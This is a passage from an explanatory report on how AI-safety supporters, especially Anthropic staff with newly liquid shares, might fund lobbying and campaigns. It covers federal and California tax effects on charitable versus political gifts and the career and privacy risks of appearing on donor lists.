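Still, the law made the big funders' preferences matter more. When Coefficient turned down an advocacy charity, the charity could still approach anyone with a DAF. A 501(c)(4) group could only approach people willing to give after-tax money, and in 2024 the AI safety movement had few rich people who did that. The law was decisive for elections, but for lobbying the preferences of a few funders look like the larger cause of the shortage, and tax law made it harder for anyone else to make up for them.

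### How much Anthropic staff money could pay for politics?

Anthropic's employees could change this, because many of them now own valuable shares that no foundation controls. The company went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. The price has moved sharply since then, so the table uses $95 throughout, roughly the price behind a widely cited estimate by the technology news site TechCrunch.

| Pool of Anthropic shares | Number of shares | Value at $95 | Could it pay for politics? |
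|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847M | $80B | No, under Anthropic's own policy |
| Company match on staff pledges | Over 550M | $53B | No, it goes to charities |
| Staff pledges | About 240M | $23B | No, they go to charities |
| Founders' pledges | About 1.34B | $128B | Yes, until the founders give the shares to charity |
| Founders' other shares | About 340M | $32B | Yes |
| Other staff shares, with no pledge | Up to about 2.9B | $277B | Yes, after vesting and tax |

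*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that about half of Anthropic's staff take part in the donation programme. The company adds three shares for every share a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share a newer employee pledges. *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic has reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September. TechCrunch used that number to estimate that staff had pledged $23 billion.

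TechCrunch's $23 billion estimate is uncertain because it depends on how many of the pledges came from longer-serving staff. The 550 million matching shares would imply pledges of about $17 billion if every pledge earned the three-to-one match, or about $52 billion if every pledge earned one-to-one. The estimate is consistent with about two thirds of the pledged shares earning the higher rate.

The $23 billion consists of promises, not money already in DAFs, and most of the shares have not reached a charity yet. Anthropic works with DAF providers such as Daffy (Pollard, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, 2026), so much of the money will probably pass through these accounts. The company pays its match in non-voting Class N shares. These generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unconnected buyer (Anthropic, *Form S-1 Registration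 Statement*, 2026), so a charity can sell them for cash.

The last row of the table is based on a limit on early sales. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026) reports that staff could sell up to 316 million shares when trading began, which was 10% of what the group held under the sale restrictions. The group therefore held roughly 3.16 billion shares. Staff had pledged only 240 million of these to charity, or about 8%, which left about 2.9 billion unpledged.

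The $277 billion is an upper limit on what current employees could spend. The group includes former employees, consultants and directors who are not founders, and some of its holdings are probably stock options or shares that have not vested. Sellers will also owe tax. If only a tenth of the total becomes cash that staff can spend, they would still have almost $28 billion, hundreds of times what Public First Action had raised by June.

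Each of Anthropic's seven founders owns about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). They have promised to give away 80% of their shares, but Canelakes notes that the company's filing calls these promises "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The promises don't legally require the money to go to a charity rather than a lobbying group. A founder who gives all the promised shares to charity will still keep about 48 million, worth more than $4 billion at $95 a share.

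Anthropic has limited what its largest pool, the Public Benefit Fund, can do. Anthropic owns the fund as a company, so the lobbying rules for private foundations do not apply to it. But Anthropic says the fund will not pay for lobbying or political contributions, according to Faisal. The $40 million that Anthropic gave to Public First Action did not come from the fund.

The matching programme gives staff a strong reason to choose charity. If an employee gives $10,000 of shares, $40,000 in total goes to charity with a three-to-one match, or $20,000 with a one-to-one match. If the employee instead sells the shares and gives the proceeds to a lobbying group, the group receives $10,000, minus any tax on the sale. To prefer the lobbying group, the employee would have to think each dollar does at least four times as much good there, or twice as much with the lower match, even before considering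 the tax deduction.

This advantage ends once the employee reaches the match limit. By early 2025, Anthropic was advertising a one-to-one match on up to 25% of an employee's equity grant. A new employee on those terms gets no match on the other 75%, so for those shares the choice between charity and politics depends on tax and on what each gift would achieve.

### When staff can sell

Anthropic staff had one chance to sell shares before the midterms. In February 2026, the company let current and former employees sell up to $6 billion of shares, although buyers struggled to find willing sellers, according to Transformer. The public listing came 16 days after the 3 November election, too late to fund that year's campaigns.

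A lock-up, an agreement that stops insiders from selling for a time after a listing, now covers most of the shares. The main dates are these:

- **19 November 2026:** Staff could sell up to 315 million shares, worth about $30 billion at $95, according to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026).
- **15 December to 2 February:** Another 1.3 billion shares become available on four dates. These include Class N shares, which mostly belong to Anthropic's business partners, so the number is not a measure of staff wealth.
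- **Spring 2027:** Many employees can sell or give away most of their shares for the first time. The lock-up for most holders ends by 17 May, and possibly sooner if the company has published its first-quarter results.
- **18 November 2027:** The founders' lock-up ends, unless third-quarter results release their shares earlier. They can sell some of them around May.

All of these dates fall well before the November 2028 federal elections. By then, Anthropic's staff could give far more to lobbying and campaigns than the AI safety movement has ever spent on them.

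The employees may not give the new money to groups that Coefficient turned down. Transformer expects critics of the industry such as PauseAI and MIRI to receive little, which raises questions about conflicts of interest as well as taste. Many employees may also let an adviser such as Coefficient or Longview choose for them, in which case the preferences that guided earlier grants would also guide the new ones.

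## What does giving up the tax deduction cost a donor?

An Anthropic engineer who gives to a lobbying group instead of a charity gives up a tax deduction. That deduction is worth nothing to some donors who earn $3 million a year, but for a donor whose shares have risen steeply, tax savings can cover more than half the cost of a charitable gift.

### Tax price and the break-even multiplier

The tax price of a gift is what each dollar costs the donor after all tax effects. If a donor gives $1 to a charity and deducts it at a rate of 35%, the tax bill falls by 35 cents, so the tax price is 65 cents. A dollar given to a 501(c)(4) group, a super PAC or a candidate does not lower the tax bill, so its tax price is $1.

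Suppose the donor is willing to end up $650 poorer. A charity can then receive $1,000, but a lobbying group can receive only $650. For the two gifts to do equal good, each dollar must do about 1.54 times as much good at the lobbying group (1,000 ÷ 650). This number is the break-even multiplier:

break-even multiplier = tax price of the political gift ÷ tax price of the charitable gift

For a cash donor, a dollar of lobbying must do at least 1 ÷ (1 − t) times as much good as a dollar of research to justify giving up the deduction, where t is the rate at which the donor deducts. At a rate of 35%, that is about 1.54. A donor who thinks lobbying does twice as much good per dollar should therefore fund lobbying, but one who thinks it does 1.3 times as much should still fund research, because the deduction more than makes up the difference.

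This calculation counts the donor's tax saving but not the Treasury's equal loss. A donor who thinks the government would have spent that money well should subtract the good it would have done. The multiplier would fall to 1 if public spending did as much good per dollar as the charity, and to about 1.48 if it did a tenth as much. People who give to reduce AI risk presumably think their chosen charities do far more good per dollar than the average federal programme, so for them the correction is small.

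### The rules for 2026

The tax law of July 2025, often called the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, made the charitable deduction less valuable from 2026. According to the IRS's *Form 1040-ES* (2026), donors who itemise can deduct only the part of their gifts that exceeds 0.5% of their adjusted gross income. A donor with an adjusted gross income of $1 million therefore can't deduct the first $5,000 of gifts.

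The law also limits what a deduction is worth to the highest earners. They pay 37% on their top slice of income, but a deduction now saves them only 35 cents on the dollar, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Tax Issues Relating to Charitable Contributions and Organizations* (2026). A single person with taxable income above $640,600, or a couple above $768,700, must reduce their itemised deductions by about 5.4% of either those deductions or their income above the threshold, whichever is less. The exact fraction is 2/37, according to Johnson & Wales University, so each dollar of deductions shrinks to 35/37 of a dollar, which saves 35 cents at the 37% rate.

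The break-even multiplier was 1.59 at the old 37% rate and is 1.54 at 35%. The new law made charitable gifts more expensive for the highest earners, so political gifts are now slightly cheaper by comparison.

Both rules fit into one formula for the personal cost of a charitable gift of X dollars:

cost = X − (X − floor) × rate

The formula gives the after-tax cost of a charitable gift of X, which is also the size of the political gift that would cost the donor the same amount. The floor is 0.5% of the donor's adjusted gross income, and if X is below it, the cost is X. The formula assumes that the donor already itemises, makes no other charitable gifts that year and stays within the yearly limit of 60% of income.

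### Three gifts of cash

A donor with an income of $5 million who gives $1 million to a charity can deduct $975,000, the amount above the $25,000 floor. At a 35% rate, the deduction saves $341,250 in tax, so the gift costs the donor $658,750. The donor could give a 501(c)(4) group $658,750 at the same personal cost, but each dollar would have to do 1.52 times as much good as a dollar at the charity for the two gifts to do equal good.

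The multiplier is slightly below 1.54 because the first $25,000 fell below the floor and earned no deduction. If the donor moves only the last $100,000 from the charity to the lobbying group, the multiplier for that $100,000 is the full 1.54, because the other $900,000 already exceeds the floor.

An engineer with an income of $3 million who gives $15,000 to a charity cannot deduct any of it, because the deduction floor at that income is also $15,000. Giving the same amount to a lobbying group therefore costs the engineer no more, and the multiplier is 1.

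This result depends on the engineer's other giving. If the engineer has already given $50,000 to charities that year, those gifts already exceed the floor. Another $15,000 to charity then costs only $9,750, and the multiplier is 1.54 again. The engineer could also put five years of gifts, $75,000, into a donor-advised fund (DAF) in one year and pay them out to charities gradually. The floor would then apply once instead of five times, so the engineer could deduct $60,000 and save $21,000, which brings the multiplier to 1.39.

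The engineer probably cannot recover the lost deduction later. According to the IRS form, donors may be able to carry such amounts into future years, but Greenberg Traurig's *New Limitations on Charitable Deductions Take Effect in 2026* (2025) explains that this applies only in years when a donor's gifts exceed one of the upper limits on deductions. A gift of 0.5% of income is far below those limits.

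One example is a single worker who earns $80,000 and takes the standard deduction of $16,100 instead of itemising. Only about 9% of people who filed returns in 2022 itemised, according to the Congressional Research Service. Before 2026, a charitable gift would have saved this worker no federal tax. Now people who do not itemise can deduct up to $1,000 of cash gifts to charity, or $2,000 for a married couple filing jointly.

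The worker pays 22% on the last dollars of income, so a $1,000 gift to charity saves $220 in tax and has a multiplier of 1.28. A $3,000 gift saves the same $220, because only the first $1,000 is deductible, and its multiplier is 1.08. The worker could therefore give $1,000 to a charity and the rest to a candidate without losing any deduction.

Someone on an ordinary income who gives a great deal may do better by itemising. For example, a single person who earns $100,000, pays $5,000 in state taxes and gives $20,000 to charity can deduct $24,500 after the $500 floor, which is $8,400 more than the standard deduction. That saves $1,848 in tax, so the multiplier for the whole gift is 1.10. Each further dollar given saves 22 cents, so the multiplier for additional gifts is 1.28.

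### Shares that have risen in value

Founders and early employees of AI companies often hold shares that cost them almost nothing. If a top earner sells $100 of these shares after holding them for more than a year, the federal government takes 23.8% of the gain, through a 20% capital gains tax and a 3.8% tax on investment income. The owner keeps $76.20, so giving the shares away costs the owner $76.20 of spendable money.

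A donor who gives the shares to a charity pays no tax on the gain and can deduct the shares' full market value. The deduction saves $35, ignoring the floor, so the gift costs $41.20. Kaufman's *Don't Sell Stock to Donate* (2025), a guide for donors, calls this treatment "bizarre" because the donor deducts a gain without having paid tax on it.

A donor who gives the shares to a 501(c)(4) group gets no deduction but also pays no tax on the gain, so the gift costs the $76.20 the donor would have kept after selling the shares and paying tax. Donors to campaigns and super PACs do not get this advantage, because *26 USC 84* treats anyone who gives appreciated property to a political organisation as having sold it at market value. They give up the same $76.20 and also owe $23.80 in tax, so the gift costs $100, the same as giving $100 in cash.

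| Cost to a top earner of giving $100 | Cash | Shares bought for almost nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 501(c)(3) charity | $65.00 | $41.20 |
| 501(c)(4) group | $100.00 | $76.20 |
| Campaign or super PAC | $100.00 | $100.00 |

For these shares, the break-even multiplier is 1.85 for a 501(c)(4) group and 2.43 for a campaign. A donor who wants to support both a charity and a candidate pays less by giving the shares to the charity and cash to the candidate. At $100 each, the two gifts cost $141.20 this way, compared with $165 the other way round.

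The figures for shares assume that the donor would otherwise sell them. If the donor would instead have kept them until death, the heirs could generally sell them without paying tax on the gain made before then. The shares would then be worth close to $100 to the family, and the multiplier for either kind of political gift would again be about 1.54.

Many employees also have much less untaxed gain than the example assumes. Technology companies often pay staff in restricted stock units, which are taxed as salary when they vest. The employee then owes gains tax only on any later rise in price. If the price has barely moved since vesting, the cash figures apply.

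### When the donor runs out of deductions

Donors can deduct gifts of long-held shares to a public charity only up to 30% of their income each year, and can carry the excess forward for five years. An employee with a steady income of $1 million who gives away $5 million of shares could deduct $300,000 a year for six years, or $1.8 million. The remaining $3.2 million would avoid capital gains tax but earn no deduction. The employee could have given those shares to a 501(c)(4) group at the same cost, so the multiplier for those shares is 1.

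Anthropic's founders are an extreme case. Each has promised to give away shares worth about $18 billion at $95 a share. Even if a founder sold all the remaining shares, 30% of the income from those sales would be less than $1.4 billion. Unless the founder has enormous income from other sources, more than nine tenths of the promised gift could never be deducted. Giving some of that nondeductible portion to a 501(c)(4) group instead of a charity would carry no tax penalty, but a super PAC would have to do about 1.31 times as much good per dollar as a charity because of the capital gains tax.

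### State taxes

The calculations so far leave out state taxes, which matter for donors in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based. *Giving and taxes*, an older post on a Stanford University website, put the combined federal and state value of the deduction at 44–48% for the state's technology workers. California's top income tax rate is now 13.3%, and the state taxes capital gains like other income.

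A Californian who pays that rate would keep $62.90 after selling $100 of old shares. With the full state deduction, giving the shares to a charity would cost the donor $14.60, and the multiplier would rise to 4.3 for a 501(c)(4) group and 6.8 for a campaign. However, California cuts high earners' itemised deductions by as much as 80%. A donor who can use only a fifth of the state deduction would pay about $25 for the charitable gift, and the multipliers would be about 2.5 for a 501(c)(4) group and 4 for a campaign. For cash, the full state deduction raises the multiplier from 1.54 to 1.93.

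### What happens to shares that a 501(c)(4) group receives

A group that sells donated shares may owe tax on the gain, which is measured from the price the donor originally paid. If the donor paid nothing, the whole sale price counts as investment income. If the group also spends money on elections in the same tax year, the U.S. Code's *§ 527. Political organizations* imposes a 21% tax on its investment income or its election spending, whichever is smaller.

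If a group sells $100,000 of these shares and spends at least as much on elections that year, it owes almost $21,000 in tax. If it spends only $30,000 on elections, it owes about $6,300. Money it passes to a super PAC also counts as election spending. Lobbying doesn't count, so a group that only lobbies owes nothing when it sells the shares.

A group can avoid the tax by selling the shares in a year when it spends nothing on elections, and using the proceeds for campaigns later. Arnold & Porter's *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare and Political Organizations* (2016) recommends this. It probably won't work if the donor gives the shares only a few weeks before an election.

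In *Donations of Appreciated Stock to Social Welfare Political* (2004), Colvin considered a gift of $100,000 in shares to a group that would spend the money on elections in the same year. The group's tax rate was then 35% and the donor's was 15%, so the group would have had $65,000 left if it sold the shares itself and $85,000 if the donor sold them first and gave the cash. Colvin therefore recommended selling first. At today's top federal rates, following that advice would leave the group with $76,200, slightly less than the roughly $79,000 it would have if it sold the shares itself.

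Colvin also warned that large gifts to 501(c)(4) groups could incur a gift tax of up to 48%. Congress exempted these gifts in December 2015, according to Adler & Colvin's *PATH Act Provides Certainty Regarding Gifts to 501(c)(4), 501(c)(5) and 501(c)(6)* (2016), and the exemption is now in the U.S. Code's *§ 2501*. Gifts to political organisations have been exempt since the 1970s, as the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 82-216* explains. So a donor can give $10 million to a super PAC or a 501(c)(4) group without owing gift tax.

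### Money already in a donor-advised fund

The break-even multiplier doesn't apply to money already in a DAF. The donor has taken the deduction and committed the money to charity, so recommending a $10,000 grant costs the same whichever charity receives it. The donor only has to decide which charity would use the money best.

A DAF can still free up cash for political gifts. A donor who had planned to give a charity $10,000 in cash can recommend a $10,000 grant from the DAF instead and use the cash for politics. But this doesn't make the political gift any cheaper, because the donor loses the deduction for giving the cash to charity, and the DAF has $10,000 less for future grants.

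Donors do best to compare charity with politics before paying into a DAF, when each $10,000 contributed would cost a top earner who has passed the floor $6,500. *End of year donation taxes 101* (2025), a guide that circulated among effective altruists, advises donors to decide by 31 December how much to set aside for charities. Political gifts earn no deduction, so they have no tax deadline.

An undecided donor can also wait, since a charitable gift made next year will still earn a deduction. Waiting is expensive mainly for people whose income is about to fall, such as an employee who has just sold a large block of shares. If the employee's deduction rate drops from 35% to 24%, putting off a $10,000 gift costs them $1,100.

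### How large a difference can tax and matching outweigh?

Employer matching can matter more than the deduction. With a one-to-one match, a top earner who gives $100 in cash pays $65 after the deduction and the charity receives $200, so the tax price falls to 32.5 cents. A match of m dollars for each dollar given raises the break-even multiplier by a factor of 1 + m. The table applies this to a top earner who is above the floor and below the yearly limits, and counts only federal tax. It includes the three-to-one match that Anthropic offered its longer-serving staff.

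| What the donor gives | Multiplier for a 501(c)(4) group | Multiplier for a campaign or super PAC |
|---|---|---|
| Cash, no match | 1.54 | 1.54 |
| Cash, one-to-one match | 3.08 | 3.08 |
| Cash, three-to-one match | 6.15 | 6.15 |
| Old shares, no match | 1.85 | 2.43 |
| Old shares, one-to-one match | 3.70 | 4.85 |
| Old shares, three-to-one match | 7.40 | 9.71 |

A donor should count an employer's match in full only if, in the donor's view, the employer's money would otherwise have done no good. If the company would have given the same amount to similar charities anyway, the donor should use the figures without a match.

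For unmatched cash, the deduction should decide the matter only when the donor thinks a political gift and a charitable one would do about equal good. Few people can estimate the good done by a dollar of lobbying to within 50%, so the deduction's factor of 1.54 will often be smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Some advisers have claimed that certain political gifts do 5 or even 25 times as much good as the alternatives. A political gift that really did 5 times as much good as a charitable one would easily justify losing the federal deduction on cash or old shares.

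A three-to-one match would reverse that decision. A campaign gift would have to do about 27 times as much good per dollar as a charitable one to be the better choice for a long-serving employee in California with old shares, a full state deduction and a three-to-one match.

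## What besides tax deters individuals from giving to politics?

Appearing on a public list of one party's donors can harm people, mainly those who might one day want a federal job. Donors will find this harm much harder to estimate than the cost of a lost tax deduction. AI safety has many people who might want such jobs, because testing or regulating advanced AI requires government staff who understand it.

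### How a donation can affect a federal job

Campaigns only have to name donors who give more than $200, but ActBlue, the website that handles most online gifts to Democrats, also names people who give less. A personnel officer can therefore find a gift of a few dollars from many years ago.

The career risk of donating depends on the job. *Considerations around career costs of political donations* (2025), an essay that circulated among effective altruists, distinguishes about 4,000 political appointees, who leave with the president who chose them, from about 2.4 million civil servants, who usually stay. Presidents traditionally screen appointees for loyalty, but the law forbids them to screen civil servants that way.

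Candidates for jobs in the second Trump administration must pass a background check that covers their political donations before they get an offer, according to Bloomberg's *Trump tests job candidates asking who won 2020 election* (2025). If the check finds a problem, they need a senior official to vouch for them. The Los Angeles Times' *Loyalty tests and MAGA checks* (2025) reported that a photograph with an opponent of Trump had been enough to stop or delay some applications.

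Civil servants also have some reason to worry about donating. The Associated Press reported in TribLive that officials had asked career staff at the National Security Council about their political contributions. Political tests for ordinary federal jobs are unconstitutional, according to the legal site Lawfare, but a rejected applicant may never learn the reason and so may have nothing to challenge. Headley (2026) reported for PolitiFact in February that the administration was close to making tens of thousands of federal workers easier to fire. According to the essay, there are about 50,000 of these jobs, and they lack the usual protections against partisan screening.

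In the best-known case, Trump withdrew Jared Isaacman's nomination to lead NASA in May 2025, citing his gifts to Democrats and ties to Elon Musk, according to The Public's Radio's *Jared Isaacman*. Isaacman instead blamed Musk's departure from government (Flying's *Isaacman Blames Withdrawal of NASA Chief Nomination on Retribution*). Trump nominated him again later that year, and the Senate confirmed him 67 to 30. His donations were still on the record, so they were not an absolute bar to the job, at least for a billionaire with powerful friends.

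An AI researcher's past employers may affect their chances of a government job more than their donations do. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, to run its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models. *Third AI leader out in a year* (Straight Arrow News) reports that the administration pushed Burns out after four days over the Anthropic connection. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that a department official said only that the department had decided to go in another direction. A researcher with a similar CV would gain little by avoiding donations that might count against them.

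### A questionnaire for possible officials

Zach Stein-Perlman, who advises donors on political gifts, shared the essay *Considerations* but did not write it. The essay includes a questionnaire for technical people who are not planning a policy career, and advises anyone who scores 11 or more not to give to Democrats, because they might be unusually useful in a Republican administration. The table shows most of the questions and an invented researcher's score.

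| Question | Points available | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Has a security clearance, or could get one | +4 or +2 | +2 |
| Would work in the Trump administration | +3 | +3 |
| Could get excited about Trump's agenda | +2 | 0 |
| Works respectfully with people of any politics | +1 | +1 |
| Has spent two years at a large AI company | +1 | +1 |
| Is reliable; regularly produces good work | +1 each | +2 |
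| Is at least 30; has a PhD or similar | +1 each | +2 |
| Is a US citizen | +1 | +1 |
| Leads an organisation | +3 | 0 |
| Is publicly tied to AI safety; has worked at a safety institution | −1 each | −2 |
| Has given to Democrats | −1 to −5 | 0 |
| **Total** | | **10** |

The researcher's score is low enough to donate, but one more point, such as one for Republican connections, would reverse the advice. Past gifts to Democrats lower the score because they have already done some of the damage that a new gift would do.

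The high threshold is based on a guess about how many very senior people with a deep knowledge of AI risk the government will need. The essay's estimate is between one and five, and it describes more than 40 openings, about 5% of those qualified, as hard to imagine. So only the best candidates need to keep a clean record. The essay's advice is stricter for people seriously considering policy careers and for students who have not chosen a career, who should generally give nothing if they are open to working for Republicans.

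Adding up points produces some odd results. If the example researcher had a clearance and led an organisation but refused to work for Trump, the score would be 12, and the questionnaire would protect a career the researcher does not want. The essay's author admits that some factors should be multiplied rather than added. The author, a technical person, consulted about seven people in policy, who sometimes disagreed about whether the same item was too strict or too lenient.

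### Neyman's p × r rule

Neyman (2025), in *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, does multiply. Eric Neyman, who researches donations in his spare time, asks donors to estimate two numbers:

- **p** is the chance that the donor will want a federal job.
- **r** is the good the donor would do in government, as a fraction of the good of electing Bores.

Neyman concludes that giving Bores $7,000 is worthwhile for donors who haven't recently given to Democrats if p × r is below 2% for a technical researcher or 1% for a policy researcher. The rule counts only the good done for the world, so donors would need to separately weigh the loss of a job they wanted.

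The thresholds come from comparing a benefit with a cost, both measured as fractions of the value of electing Bores:

benefit = 0.07% × 3 ≈ 0.2%

cost to a technical researcher = 50% × 20% × p × r = 10% × p × r

The two are equal when p × r is 2%. For a policy researcher, Neyman doubles the 20% to 40%, which halves the threshold. All the inputs are guesses:

| Input | Neyman's guess |
|---|---|
| Increase in Bores's chance of winning from $7,000 on launch day | 0.07 percentage points |
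| Total benefit if the donor also supports similar candidates later | 3 times as much |
| Good the same money would do outside politics | Roughly none |
| Chance that some administration discriminates by donation | 50% |
| Chance that a donation then costs a technical researcher the job | 20% |
| The same chance for a policy researcher | 40% |
| p for a typical technical researcher | 5–10% |
| r for a typical technical researcher | 1–3% |

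A technical researcher at the top of both ranges has a p of 10% and an r of 3%, so p × r is 0.3%. The expected career loss is then 0.03% of the value of electing Bores. This is about a seventh of the benefit of giving, so the researcher should give.

A policy researcher at a Washington think tank might have a 40% chance of seeking a federal job and the same r of 3%. Then p × r is 1.2%, just over the limit, so the researcher should not give. If the chance were 30%, p × r would be 0.9% and the answer would change. Neyman also thinks the choice is close for most policy researchers.

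Few people can estimate their own r. An r of 3% means that about 33 people like the donor, working in government, would do as much good as Bores in Congress. The estimate should count only the donor's improvement over whoever would otherwise get the job.

The thresholds also depend on what else the donor does. Neyman triples the benefit because he assumes the donor will keep supporting exceptional candidates. For a single gift, the thresholds fall to about 0.7% and 0.35%. They also fall if the money would have done some good elsewhere. A donor who thinks a charity would do half as much good with it should halve them. The typical technical researcher still passes either test, but many policy researchers would not.

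The essay similarly estimates that giving more than $10,000 to Democrats makes a civil service job about 20% harder to get. But Neyman refers readers to the essay, so the two figures may not be independent. Neyman is "really uncertain" about the whole calculation.

### Why a small gift can be worse than none

A $250 gift helps a candidate about a twenty-eighth as much as a $7,000 gift, but both put the donor's name on the same list. If both do the same harm to the donor's career, Neyman's limit on p × r for a technical researcher falls from 2% for the larger gift to 0.07% for the smaller one. The researcher with a p × r of 0.3% should therefore give either nothing or more than about $1,050. Stein-Perlman similarly advises people who plan to give Democrats less than $1,000 for the first time to consider giving either nothing or more than $1,000.

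People in AI policy told Daniel Filan that colleagues had accidentally ruled themselves out of jobs by giving less than $10. Filan (2025), in *Consider not donating under $100 to political candidates*, warned that even $3 could do serious damage. *Considerations* repeats a story about someone who lost an important appointment because they had given Hillary Clinton $25 years earlier. These stories are second-hand, and the author of *Considerations* had heard none like them about civil service jobs. Applicants can also overcome small gifts more easily than large ones, according to the essay, so the harm rises somewhat with the amount.

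Someone who has already given to Democrats, or has often criticised Republicans in public, has less to lose by giving to a Democrat now. Neyman thinks a safety team leader who gave a Democrat $1,000 in 2022 should probably give to Bores, but considers it borderline if that person has never donated.

### Are these worries exaggerated?

Marcus Abramovitch, replying to Neyman, called effective altruists "far too paranoid" about career costs and wrote, "Nobody cares." He argued that people rarely look up each other's donations, that a gift to a candidate who takes AI risk seriously is easy to defend, and that politicians forgive worse things. JD Vance, for example, once compared Trump to Hitler and later became Trump's vice president.

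Another commenter, Dicentra, said it was false and irresponsible to claim that nobody checks. Government employees had told Dicentra that the administration was illegally checking people's support for Democrats. Bloomberg's reporting also contradicts Abramovitch, at least for political appointments. Vance's career is weak evidence about ordinary applicants, who cannot win Trump over in person.

Abramovitch later retreated by "maybe 20%" and made a better argument, that people overestimate p, their chance of moving into government. This fits Neyman's guess of 5–10% for technical researchers, but it does not help someone who is already applying for federal jobs.

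The essay also suggests that strong versions of the worry "might be a little like giving into blackmail". If everyone who understands AI safety stays off the donor lists, politicians who support it will face hostile super PACs without their natural supporters. But blackmail is meant to change the victim's behaviour, whereas a personnel office that screens donors mainly wants loyal staff. It would probably keep screening whether or not AI researchers gave money, so a single researcher who donated in defiance would lose a job without weakening the practice. The argument works better for a group, since a candidate would notice if hundreds of donors stayed away.

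### Privacy and immigration

Some donors want to keep their politics private even though they will never work for the government. Transformer's article on hard money named Jan Leike, a prominent Anthropic researcher, and reported gifts of more than $24,000. The filings also mistakenly listed one donor of $17,500 as an OpenAI employee after that person had moved to Anthropic.

Journalists can also use the records against an employer. In 2025 the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic backers gave $174M to Democrats* linked such gifts to the company's approval as a federal AI supplier. One reply to Filan suggested that an organisation that wants both parties' trust might therefore hesitate to hire many donors to the same party. The essay's author knew of no case in which an ordinary employee's donations had harmed an organisation that did not work directly with the government.

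There are few ways to support a candidate privately. The law allows anonymous cash gifts of up to $50, and giving through another person to hide the source is a crime. A 501(c)(4) group can usually keep a donor's name private, but *Considerations* estimates that a gift to such a group is less than a fifth as effective at helping a candidate as a gift to the campaign. On that estimate, a donor would have to give a group more than $35,000 to match $7,000 given directly.

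Green-card holders may legally donate, but some told Neyman they feared that a gift to Democrats could harm a later application for citizenship. Neyman put the chance that such a gift would block citizenship at 1–2%. The immigration service now screens applicants' social media for "anti-American activities" and has brought back neighbourhood investigations, according to NPR's *2025 was one of most volatile years ever for U.S. naturalizations* (2026). Neither measure shows that officials check donations, but even a 1% risk of being denied citizenship could reasonably deter someone from giving $7,000.

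### Nobody else can give the money for them

The cap on hard money prevents rich supporters from making up for donors who stay away. If 20 policy researchers each decide not to give $7,000, the candidate loses $140,000. Brennan's *Donation recommendations for effective altruists (July 2026)* puts the cost of giving the maximum to every candidate on its list at $64,000, which is the same for a well-paid professional as for Dustin Moskovitz.

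Political donors also have to decide for themselves whom to support, whereas charitable donors can give to a fund whose staff compare projects for them. Kaufman (2026) writes in *Coming Around To Political Donations* that campaign-finance rules prevent such funds from working for candidates. An ordinary PAC can pool gifts, but the law also caps how much it can give each candidate. Kaufman read Neyman's analysis, talked to friends and spoke briefly with Bores before giving, which is a lot of work for a gift of at most $7,000.

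Charity evaluators have not filled this gap. In *My working group on the best donation opportunities*, Neyman (2025) explains that they vet grants slowly and avoid recommending candidates, partly for legal reasons. Neyman, Stein-Perlman and a few others began doing this work in their spare time in 2025.

### Launch days and private advice

Campaigns also ask donors to decide quickly. Neyman published the case for Bores on 20 October 2025, the day Bores entered the race, and urged readers to give that day. Campaigns often announce how much they raised in their first 24 hours, and a large total can attract endorsements and discourage rivals. One of Bores's opponents had raised $683,000 on his first day.

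Neyman apologised for the rush and told anyone who felt unable to judge the case to wait, though waiting would make the gift about 20% less effective. That is a small loss for a donor who needs a few weeks to check the candidate or consider how the gift might affect a future job. Two days later, Scott Wiener launched his campaign for Nancy Pelosi's seat, before she had said whether she would retire. Neyman also warned people in federal policy that backing a challenger to such a powerful incumbent could hurt their careers. Pelosi announced her retirement the next month.

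Much of the other advice is available only in private. Neyman's group invited people who give at least $30,000 a year to email for its recommendations. Stein-Perlman asked for messages from people ready to give $20,000 or more to politicians and PACs. Someone with $7,000 to give to one candidate meets neither threshold, although hard money depends on many donors of that size.

Neyman says that most of the other political opportunities are too sensitive to discuss publicly. A published ranking could help a candidate's opponents, but secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Commenters were arguing over the career advice in Neyman's public post about Bores within hours of its publication, while people who receive recommendations by email have to rely much more on the judgement of a few volunteers.

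## Who urged safety donors to give to politics, and what was their argument?

The public case for political giving took shape in a handful of blog and forum posts between May 2025 and June 2026. The writers agreed that AI safety donors gave too much to research, but disagreed about what to fund instead. Some wanted more lobbyists, and others thought candidates were a much better use of the money.

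### The advisers

Jason Green-Lowe, the executive director of the Center for AI Policy, began in May 2025 with an appeal for money to keep the group open. The group needed at least $1.6 million a year to keep its ten staff and had about $150,000 left, enough for that month. In 2024, several donors had given six-figure sums after half an hour on Zoom, but now eight funders, including Open Philanthropy and Longview, had declined to help. None gave Green-Lowe a specific criticism. They said that other projects looked more promising, that politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer, or that other people had told them the group was not worth funding.

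The appeal opened a series of seven posts, *An Activist View of AI Governance*, in which Green-Lowe argued that the field had its priorities backwards. Green-Lowe used staff pages and LinkedIn to count the equivalent of about 203 full-time researchers on US AI governance and 56 full-time advocates, or 3.6 researchers for each advocate. Green-Lowe compared the researchers to surveyors on a building site, where one surveyor can greatly help a thousand builders but a sixth is almost no help to a lone carpenter. Green-Lowe concluded that donors should fund every existing advocacy group generously and that many researchers should retrain as advocates.

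The count is rough. It leaves out the Center's own ten employees, whom Green-Lowe expected to lose their jobs. Including them lowers the ratio to about 3.1. The count also covers only governance, although *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a later post with the same message, applies it to AI safety as a whole. A ratio also can't show where the next person would be most useful. For example, modern armies have more people in support than in combat, but that doesn't mean they need fewer mechanics.

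On 1 October 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman replied in a few lines to Eevee's question about which lobbying groups to support. Stein-Perlman felt good about giving to two 501(c)(4) groups, the AI Policy Network and the Secure AI Project, which works on state AI bills, but wrote that some gifts to politicians and PACs seemed "5x as impactful as the best c4s".

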